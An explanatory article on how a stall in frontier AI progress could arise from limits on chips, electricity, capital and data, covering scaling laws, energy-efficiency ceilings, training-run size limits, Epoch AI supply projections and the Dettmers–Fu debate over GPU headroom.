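# Planning for a Stall in AI Progress Caused by Hardware and Compute Limits

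## What a compute-limited stall is, and why anyone plans for one

A compute-limited stall would be a period of several years in which the most capable AI systems stop improving, or nearly stop, because their developers can no longer add computing power as they used to. No such stall had occurred by late 2026. Planners consider the possibility because AI has come to depend on very fast growth in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the computing power that went into the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

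Growth at this pace cannot last indefinitely. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about 0.2 gigawatts of electric power for its computing at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to company figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is roughly a tripling each year. Five more years of tripling would take the company to about 460 gigawatts. Since 1.9 gigawatts can supply about 1.5 million average American homes, 460 would supply about 365 million, more than twice as many as the United States has. Nobody knows whether the growth will slow in two years or ten, or whether it will slow gently.

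### Compute and its three uses

"Compute" means the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and experiment with them. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters. A computer multiplies and adds these numbers to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as the next word of an answer. Training adjusts the parameters over a vast number of examples until the outputs improve. Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part.

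Most of this arithmetic takes place on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games, where the same simple calculation has to run on millions of points at once. An ordinary processor works quickly through a few long sequences of varied instructions; a GPU performs thousands of multiplications side by side, which is what a neural network needs. The H100, a GPU from the American company Nvidia, can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, close to a million billion. In practice GPUs stand idle for much of the time while data reach them from memory or from other chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that developers get 15 to 35 per cent of the peak rate in the main phase of training, and they convert FLOP into money with this formula:

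cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The largest publicly known training run in an Epoch AI summary used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. At 30 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the formula gives about 470 million GPU-hours and a cost of about $940 million. The run would take 195 days on 100,000 H100s.

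AI developers use compute to train models, to test ideas at smaller scale before committing to a big run (experimental compute), and to run finished models for users (inference compute). A model uses compute each time someone asks it a question, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, though the estimate rests on investor documents from September of that year, so the last quarter's spending is a projection. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Denain and Wu found that the share was also low at two much smaller Chinese developers, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. Epoch AI reports that by 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute roughly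 evenly between inference and research and development.

The three uses draw largely on the same chips, so a developer that runs short of compute can cut experiments to protect its paying users, or do the reverse. For the same reason, the size of a single training run is a poor gauge of how much compute a company has. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, while its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

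### Scaling laws

Developers buy so much compute because of an empirical regularity. Training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance, as Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts it. A scaling law gives the regularity a mathematical form. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss of a language model, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a smooth power law as the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of compute goes up. The blogger manishklach, in *Pretraining Scaling in Large Language Models*, gives the formulas, which share one shape. For compute it is

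L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

where L is the loss, C the training compute, C₀ a constant and α a small positive number. Take α = 0.05 as an illustration, and a model that starts with a loss of 3.00.

| Training compute | Loss | Improvement | Extra compute it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3.00 | | |
| 10 units | 2.67 | 0.33 | 9 units |
| 100 units | 2.38 | 0.29 | 90 units |
| 1,000 units | 2.12 | 0.26 | 900 units |

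Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent and costs ten times as much as the one before. To halve the loss, a developer would need about a million times the original compute. The speed of improvement therefore depends on how fast compute grows. The loss falls by 7.7 per cent a year if compute grows fivefold each year, and by 3.4 per cent if compute doubles. It does not fall at all if compute stays constant, however large the amount.

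The formula describes only part of AI progress, for two reasons. First, it predicts loss rather than capability, and a small fall in loss can come with a large gain at some tasks and none at others. It also covers only the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, whereas recent models get much of their skill from later phases. Second, the formula assumes that methods stay fixed. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means they lower the compute that a given capability requires. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If compute doubles while methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold. If compute stays flat, the same improvement in methods still triples effective compute. It is disputed whether methods would improve as much without growth in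 compute, since researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute.

### What "plateau" can mean

The word "plateau" covers several situations. Compute may stop growing. It may grow more slowly, say by 50% a year instead of quadrupling. Or it may grow as fast as ever while each increase improves capability less than the last one did, perhaps because good training data have run out. Only the first two can produce a compute-limited stall. Falling returns are a separate problem with different remedies, but they can also slow the growth of compute, because investors who see less improvement for their money may pay for fewer chips.

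If chip sales went flat, the total number of chips in use would still grow for a time, because installed chips keep working for years. The computing capacity that is added each quarter is still growing, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant.

The terms "stall" and "slowdown" here refer to capability rather than compute. In a stall, frontier capability (that of the most capable general models at a given time) stops or nearly stops improving for several years. In a slowdown, it keeps improving, but markedly more slowly than it has since 2024. By an Epoch AI measure, the best models have improved almost twice as fast since then as in the two years before. A halt in compute growth could lead to either outcome. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models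 growth in capability as proportional to growth in compute, and on that assumption a complete halt would cause a stall. If algorithms kept getting more efficient on the old hardware, the halt would cause only a slowdown.

Two measures are widely used to judge whether AI capability has stopped improving. One is the time horizon, introduced by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. METR's tasks come mostly from software work.

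The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty statistically from the results of the models that have taken it, and gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. The zero point and units are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index began, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The index shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines, chiefly that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests.

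### Four causes and how long they might last

Of the possible causes of a stall, the physical limits of chips would take the longest to set in and to overcome. For decades, chipmakers have made computing cheaper by shrinking transistors, the switches that do the calculating, and by getting more operations out of each unit of electricity. Present designs can't keep improving in either way indefinitely. A different kind of chip might get past these limits where more spending would not, but it could take a decade or more to reach mass production. In the meantime, manufacturers could still make more chips of the existing quality, so physical limits alone would probably slow growth in computing power rather than stop it.

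A supply shortage is a more ordinary problem. An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory stacked beside it, and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins the two. It then needs a building and electricity. The scarcest of these inputs limits how much the others can be used. In 2025, packaging and memory held back production, not processors, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Such shortages last about as long as it takes to build factories and power plants, which is years. The blogger Alderson expects the present one to worsen through 2026 and 2027 and to ease when new chip factories open in 2028. This is one observer's guess, though the reasoning from construction times is sound.

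Capital could run out while chips are still available. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, further growth in spending depends on reserves, lenders and shareholders, and the lenders and shareholders can change their minds within months. How long a funding shortage would last depends on how soon AI revenue justified new investment, which can't be predicted from chip engineering. Recovery could be quick if factories still had spare capacity, but slow if suppliers had cancelled their expansion plans.

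A supply shock is a sudden loss of chips, materials or electricity, as distinct from a gradual fall in growth. The obvious place for one is Taiwan, home of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Scientific American. An interruption to shipping or power might last weeks. If an earthquake or a war destroyed factories, replacing them would take years, as building any chip plant does. Existing data centres elsewhere would keep running, so users would still have the models they had before, but developers would struggle to add capacity or replace failed chips.

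### The level from which a stall would begin

A stall that began in late 2026 would leave very capable systems in use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google completed its Gemini 4 series and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within ten days in November, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best time horizon had reached about 12 hours by February, according to a METR figure in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which cautions that this does not imply equal autonomy in real work. Judgement lags behind problem-solving. thezvi's review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, credits GPT-6.2 Astra with solving extremely hard problems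 but complains that it often fails to grasp what the user wanted. Compute growth shows no sign of halting either. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### Scenarios in place of forecasts

Earlier warnings of a compute slowdown came too soon. In the early 2020s CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that growth in training compute could not continue for long and might already be slowing, because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply and large numbers of processors were hard to coordinate. By its figures, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of a landmark 2012 model, or about fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The obstacles were real,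 but companies spent far more to overcome them than CSET expected. Plans that relied on CSET's timing would have been wrong, but its mistake does not show that growth will never slow.

Scenario planning is a method for such cases. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future might go, and planners test a plan against several that differ sharply. The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 from five important and highly uncertain factors, including the capability of AI systems. It gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. It then discarded those that contradicted themselves or seemed implausible, and asked experts to choose five from the remaining 13. The office assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios and does not offer them as predictions.

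Suppose a hospital is about to sign a five-year contract because it expects AI models to be far better and cheaper by the third year. Its managers can ask whether the contract would still make sense if that year's models were barely better and each query cost more. If it wouldn't, they can negotiate a way out before signing. They don't need to estimate when a stall might come to see this weakness. They should also check that the contract would make sense if progress were rapid, since one that suits only a stall is just as fragile.

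Scenario planning doesn't assign probabilities. Planners can use a scenario to see that a plan would fail, but not to decide how much to spend on preventing the failure, because that depends on how likely the scenario is. They have to estimate that likelihood themselves, or start with measures that are cheap or useful in several futures, such as an exit clause or a second supplier.

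## Physical limits of chips

Physics limits how little energy a calculation can use, how quickly data can reach a processor and how many chips can usefully share one training run. At the present rate of improvement, some of these limits are decades away, but others already constrain how engineers design chips.

### The energy cost of an operation

The physicist Rolf Landauer identified the most basic limit. Erasing one bit of information releases an amount of heat of at least

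E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The H100 draws up to 700 watts and performs at most 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation costs about 7 × 10^-13 joules. That is some 250 million times Landauer's bound.

Very little of this gap is usable. An operation erases far more than one bit. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and one for 16-bit numbers needs roughly sixteen times as many. A bit that held only kT ln 2 of energy would flip at random, because heat jostles the electrons with about as much energy. Storing it reliably probably takes ten to a hundred times that much energy. The chip must also charge the wires between its transistors, and in present designs nearly all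 of that energy turns into heat.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated for Epoch AI how much of the gap engineers could close. CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all present processors. Their model gives the energy of one operation as

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

where Q is the energy per transistor switch, N the number of switches per operation (with one wire charged per switch), C the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the average wire length and V the voltage. Each quantity gets a range that runs from cautious to very optimistic. The voltage falls from today's 0.7 volts to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6, for instance, and the wires shorten from about 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190.

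They then drew values from these ranges at random, many times over. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The estimate is loose: one standard deviation either way runs from about 40 times to about 1,000 times. Even a chip at the central estimate would use about a million times Landauer's bound for each operation. (The paper prints the bound as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip is trivial beside the other uncertainties.)

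Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take nearly eight doublings, or about 21 years. Starting from the H100's release in 2022, GPUs would reach it in the early 2040s, and the standard deviation gives a range of about 2036 to 2049. Progress could slow well before then if the easier improvements run out.

Efficiency gains account for little of the growth in AI compute. On the same trend, efficiency has grown about 29 per cent a year, doubling every 2.7 years, whereas training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. The remaining factor of nearly four a year has come from more chips, longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic.

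The cost of energy also sets a lower limit on the price of computing, but current prices are far above it. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculate that running it for five years would take about $3,000 of electricity. If the chips were free, a user's total cost would fall about elevenfold, and only cheaper power or more efficient chips could reduce it further.

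### Smaller transistors and more heat

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, mainly because transistors shrink. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but as that energy approaches the energy of random thermal motion, the transistor starts to switch by itself. An article from about 2023 in the magazine Asterisk cites an estimate that this happens when the gate, which turns the current on and off, is 4 to 5 nanometres long. Estimates collected by Ho and colleagues range from 0.5 to 3 nanometres, so the exact limit is uncertain. Manufacturers also print circuits with light, which can't draw features much smaller than its wavelength. Asterisk reports that the chair of the industry's technology roadmap expected this method to reach its limit around 2029.

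The names of manufacturing processes overstate how far chip features have shrunk. In a "3-nanometre" process, neighbouring gates sit 48 nanometres apart. The 2022 industry roadmap projected that this spacing would shrink to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the spacing shrinks equally in both directions, a chip of the same size will hold about 1.6 times as many transistors after 15 years, compared with about 180 times as many under Moore's law.

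Manufacturers can also stack transistors in layers, but stacking makes heat harder to remove. An H100 gives off 700 watts from 814 square millimetres of silicon, more than ten times the heat per unit area of a typical electric hob. A second layer that used as much power would double the heat that has to leave through the same surface. Memory is especially sensitive to heat. Its cells lose data faster when hot, so the chip must refresh them more often, which produces more heat.

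Engineers have escaped such limits before. In the early 2000s the industry expected leakage, the current that flows through transistors when they are switched off, to dominate processors' power use by the end of the decade, but it never did. The forecast was based on extrapolating from the transistor design of the time, which manufacturers later replaced with a raised, fin-like one that cut leakage by orders of magnitude.

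According to Asterisk, the price of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen, even though GPU speed kept doubling about every two years. Designers have therefore had to improve value for money by using transistors more effectively, including in specialised circuits for the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on.

### Moving data

Arithmetic takes little energy compared with fetching the numbers. The table shows the energy needed to move one 16-bit number, calculated from typical per-bit figures from Ho and colleagues. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

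| Step | Energy (picojoules) | Relative to one operation |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Moving a number across the chip | 9.6 | 64 |
| Reading a number from main memory | 80 | about 530 |
| Sending a number off the chip | 16 to 160 | about 110 to 1,070 |

Smaller transistors do little to reduce the energy used by a chip's wiring, because a wire of a given length takes about the same energy to charge regardless of the size of the transistors it connects. The capacitance of chip wiring hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

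A chip can only work efficiently if it uses each number many times after fetching it. Matrix multiplication allows this. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers, and each input is used in 1,000 multiplications.

Processors need to reuse data more than they once did, because they have sped up faster than memory. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) lists the specifications of three generations of Nvidia servers. In the time it takes to read one number from memory and write one back, the V100 server could perform 278 multiplications, the A100 server 401 and the H100 server 591. This mismatch hurts inference most. To produce the next word for a single user, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory and uses each one about once. Companies therefore process many users' requests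 together, so that the chip can read the parameters once for the whole group.

One forecast based on the memory bottleneck has already proved badly wrong. Asterisk reported that memory speed had risen 30-fold in 20 years while processor speed had risen 90,000-fold. The article assumed that developers would let the time spent on memory no more than double, and calculated that training compute could therefore grow only threefold by 2030, in which case GPT-5 might arrive in 2040. At fivefold annual growth, compute triples in about eight months, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The calculation treated memory speed as fixed for the whole training run, but every added chip brings its own memory. Programmers also found ways to read memory less often, such as FlashAttention, which tripled the training speed of GPT-2, an early language model. The article did mention that such remedies might loosen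 its limit.

### Fewer bits per number

Using numbers with fewer bits saves energy, memory and data traffic. Ho and colleagues use a rule that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so multiplying 4-bit numbers takes a sixteenth of the energy of multiplying 16-bit ones. Chip designers have moved from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 within a few years, and much of the advertised gain in speed comes from this change.

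Chips can't keep gaining speed for long by using fewer bits per number. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Halving the bits twice more would leave a single bit, which can take only two values. Some of the gain from 4-bit arithmetic is still to come, since developers have trained most models at higher precision, but this limit is closer than any other described here.

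### Delay within one training run

Tens of thousands of chips have to work in step to train a frontier model. They process a batch of text, combine their results, adjust the parameters and only then start on the next batch. Within each batch, the calculation passes through the network's layers in order. More chips can share the work of a layer, but they can't start a layer before the previous one has finished.

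Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month run could become before these delays filled all three months. They assumed a network of 100 blocks, each needing four sequential matrix multiplications per batch, and at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication and its communication.

- One batch takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 = 3,600 microseconds, so three months allow about 2.2 billion batches.
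- At 4 million tokens per batch, the model sees at most 8.8 × 10^15 tokens.
- A common rule of thumb calls for 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives a model of 4.4 × 10^14 parameters.
- Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run comes to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

On these assumptions no number of chips could complete a larger run in the time.

Efficiency falls much sooner, because the links between chips carry a limited amount of data per second. For H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the threshold at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, beyond which utilisation drops below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. Larger runs remain possible but use chips less and less efficiently. In a typical case, eight times as many chips would do only four times the work. The threshold is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025, the largest publicly known training run. If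 training compute grew fivefold each year, it would reach the threshold by late 2027.

Different assumptions move it a long way.

| Assumption for H100-based training | Run size at which efficiency drops (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Hardware as sold | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10^29 |
| Nvidia's fastest link between all chips, not just within a server | 4 × 10^29 |
| Fastest link and delays cut to a tenth | 5 × 10^31 |
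| Hardware as sold, much larger batches | 3 × 10^33 |

Batch size affects the absolute ceiling most. The ceiling rises with the square of the batch size, so doubling the batch quadruples the largest possible run. But beyond a certain size, a bigger batch barely improves each adjustment of the parameters, and researchers don't know how fast that threshold rises as models get larger. The table's last row relies on a growth rate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported and that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Their model also rests on the generous assumption that chips never fail.

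A developer would probably run out of money before reaching the absolute ceiling, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. The calculation also covers only a single training run on text. A company can spread its experiments and its users' requests over many separate clusters, where these delays matter far less.

### Optical, analogue and reversible chips

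The 200-fold ceiling on efficiency applies only to conventional chips. Ho and colleagues excluded several technologies that don't meet all of its assumptions, such as reversible circuits. These circuits never erase information, so Landauer's bound does not apply to them, and they recover most of the energy stored in their transistors. But they need very precise signal timing, which would require redesigning chips from scratch.

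Analogue chips represent numbers as continuous quantities such as voltages. One candidate component is the memristor, whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through it. The current through a memristor equals the voltage multiplied by its conductance. A grid of memristors could therefore store a model's parameters and multiply by them without fetching anything from memory. In the laboratory, researchers have made memristors about 1 nanometre across.

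Optical chips calculate with light. An experimental optical switch has run a million times faster than a transistor, but the channels that guide light must be hundreds of nanometres wide, so an optical chip can hold far fewer switches than a conventional one. Asterisk estimated that all such alternatives could bring a gain of between five and 1,000 times, but said that it might never come. Mass production may be a decade or more away, so a stall that began in the next few years could end before these technologies were ready.

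### Dettmers and Fu on how much room is left

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues that conventional chips have almost no room left to improve. He starts from the pattern behind scaling laws, in which steady improvement in AI takes exponentially growing resources. He says better GPUs supplied that growth for years, so developers got steady improvement for roughly steady spending.

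In his account, GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, chipmakers have relied on features they can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, high-bandwidth memory, better units for moving data, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. Growth would then depend on exponentially rising spending, and he writes that this leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

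The argument is strongest on numerical precision, which is Dettmers's own research field and clearly cannot go much lower. It is weakest on spending, because developers' costs have risen rather than staying roughly steady. OpenAI's use of electric power about tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Efficiency gains, as calculated above, account for only a small part of the growth in training compute. Even if GPUs stopped improving, developers could buy more of them.

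Dan Fu, a computer scientist who leads work on GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of his essay, he argued that developers use their existing chips inefficiently. Leading training runs often reach only about 20 per cent of the chips' peak speed, and inference often stays below 10 per cent. He saw 4-bit training as another untapped gain. He also pointed out that the models of 2025 had come from older hardware, and that the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs was not yet visible.

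This headroom is useful but small compared with the growth it would have to replace. Raising utilisation from 20 to 40 per cent would double useful compute once, whereas training compute growing fivefold a year doubles every five months. Even perfect utilisation would provide only one year's growth, and it is unattainable because chips sit idle largely while waiting for data. Part of the unused capacity Fu describes is therefore due to the bottleneck Dettmers describes. In the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), where they discussed their essays, Dettmers again emphasised the data-movement bottleneck, and Fu emphasised the gains still available from better software.

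Evidence from 2026 favours Fu on the near term. In September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips of the Grace Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, and that 400,000 more GPUs were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that his wording could refer to racks of 72 GPUs, but that would mean an implausible 7.2 million GPUs. Huang also has an interest in the claim, since Nvidia makes the chips and has invested $30 billion in OpenAI. If he is right, the first results from the larger clusters were good. Besides its FrontierMath result, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, using the organisers' standard software. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this came from the chips and how much from better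 methods.

Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, and Astra counts against that. His claim about GPUs is harder to judge. The Blackwell racks connect 72 GPUs through Nvidia's fastest link, where an H100 server connected eight. This eases the communication problem, but it is also the kind of rack-level gain that Dettmers expected to come last. His claim is about performance per dollar and per watt, and Huang gave no figures for either. Dettmers's two-year period ends in December 2027.

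Tim Dettmers made an earlier prediction of this kind that came too soon. Some years ago, as a PhD student posting as tim_dettmers, he wrote that chips would reach hard physical limits "within a couple of years" and that models would then improve little. He thought another hundredfold gain in capability was realistic, but that expecting more was wishful thinking unless quantum computers could provide it. Chips and models both kept improving well past that date. He did correctly expect help from mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by using only part of the network for each piece of text. The obstacles he listed, such as heat, the size of atoms and the speed of light, remain, but he underestimated how long engineers and investors could work around them.

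### A ceiling without a date

Physics limits how much computation a conventional chip can do per joule, and probably also limits the size of a single training run. When developers will reach either limit depends on how quickly engineers use up the remaining room for improvement, and on whether they find ways to use larger batches or develop a different kind of chip.

Physics also places no practical limit on how many chips a company can own. A training run at the 2 × 10^28 FLOP turning point would need about 8.7 million H100s for three months and cost about $38 billion, at the 30 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for Grok 4. Whether anyone could assemble that many chips depends on factories, power stations and lenders.

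## How far chips, power and money allow compute to grow

A supply projection estimates the largest training run developers could carry out by a given year. Forecasters list what a run needs, such as electricity and chips, estimate how much of each will be available, and convert each amount into FLOP. They take the smallest result as the limit on the run's size.

In 2024 Epoch AI used this method and concluded that training compute could probably keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Enough has happened since to check most of the estimate.

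### The 2024 projection

| Input | Supply expected in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
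| Delays between chips | Networks of 2024 | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

An H100 equivalent is any quantity of AI chips with the same peak speed as one H100. The chip figures in the table cover only the chips available for a single run, excluding those used by other companies or for other purposes. In the simulation behind these ranges, fast growth in GPU production usually came with fast growth in electricity supply, because large investments in one would probably bring investments in the other. Together, the limits allowed a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and about what fourfold annual growth would reach.

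The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and networking, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

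American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts. Growing at 15 per cent a year, they would reach 90 by 2030. Websites, cloud storage and other ordinary uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and devoted 80 per cent of its share to one training run, it would have 8 gigawatts, slightly more than it needed. Electricity was therefore the input most likely to run short, followed by chips.

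### How the projection has held up

Electricity for AI has grown faster than projected. The projection was that the largest company would have about 5 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and OpenAI's internal target for 2027 is in the low double digits. Some of that capacity will be outside the United States, but the companies could fall well short of these figures and still be ahead of the projection.

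Single sites are also on course. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the largest site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site would pass 5 gigawatts in about 2028. Sites usually draw less power than their capacity, and Epoch AI warns that one data centre may run many separate jobs.

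Growth in chip production has stayed within the projected range. Epoch AI expected the number of AI processors made each year to grow by 30 to 100 per cent annually and the speed of each by 44 per cent, so that their total computing power would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Memory and packaging limited output in 2025, as Epoch AI had projected. The rest of the process had room to grow, because the H100s forecast for 2024 needed only about 5 per cent of the capacity of one of TSMC's advanced production lines, and Nvidia could outbid phone makers for more.

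Data is the input where the estimate now looks most doubtful. It used the same rules of thumb as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, including 20 training tokens per parameter. For D tokens and r tokens per parameter, they give a total of

C = 6 × D² / r

Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) cites research on mixture-of-experts models and suggests that the best ratio may be 240 tokens per parameter for those that use only a very small part of their network at a time. That would cut the largest useful training run on a given stock of text to a twelfth. With 400 trillion tokens, the low end of the 2024 range, the limit would fall from about 5 × 10^28 FLOP to 4 × 10^27.

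The largest text collections disclosed by then held about 40 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat text about five times in training with little loss, which would provide the equivalent of 200 trillion tokens. They can also have an existing model write new training text, although Epoch AI estimated that this would roughly double the compute needed. A shortage of text would reduce the benefit of extra compute in the first phase of training, but it would not stop companies from buying chips or using them for other purposes.

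The 2024 projection assumed that the leading developer would devote 80 per cent of its compute to training new models, and that nearly all of this would be available for one run. But final training runs took only a small part of OpenAI's compute in 2024. The projection is therefore better read as an upper limit on what a company could do if it used most of its compute to train one model. Actual runs may be far smaller even when there is no shortage.

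### Longer waits for larger projects

Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in September 2025, argued that compute growth would soon slow even if every input remained available. They attributed the slowdown to lead time, which they measured from planning a new model to releasing it. A small developer can rent chips within days, but a large one has to wait for a new data centre, and a still larger one for a new chip factory.

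| Spending by one developer | What the expansion requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | New equipment in an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
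| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times matter in this argument because investors are cautious. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide whether to fund the next. The longer each project takes, the later they learn whether it paid off. Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, though in a closing caveat they put it at eight months and say it could be four. OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when they wrote. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived around 2030, but they estimate that longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

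The first year of evidence goes against them. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, and 2.2-fold growth would have brought that to $29 billion by mid-2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

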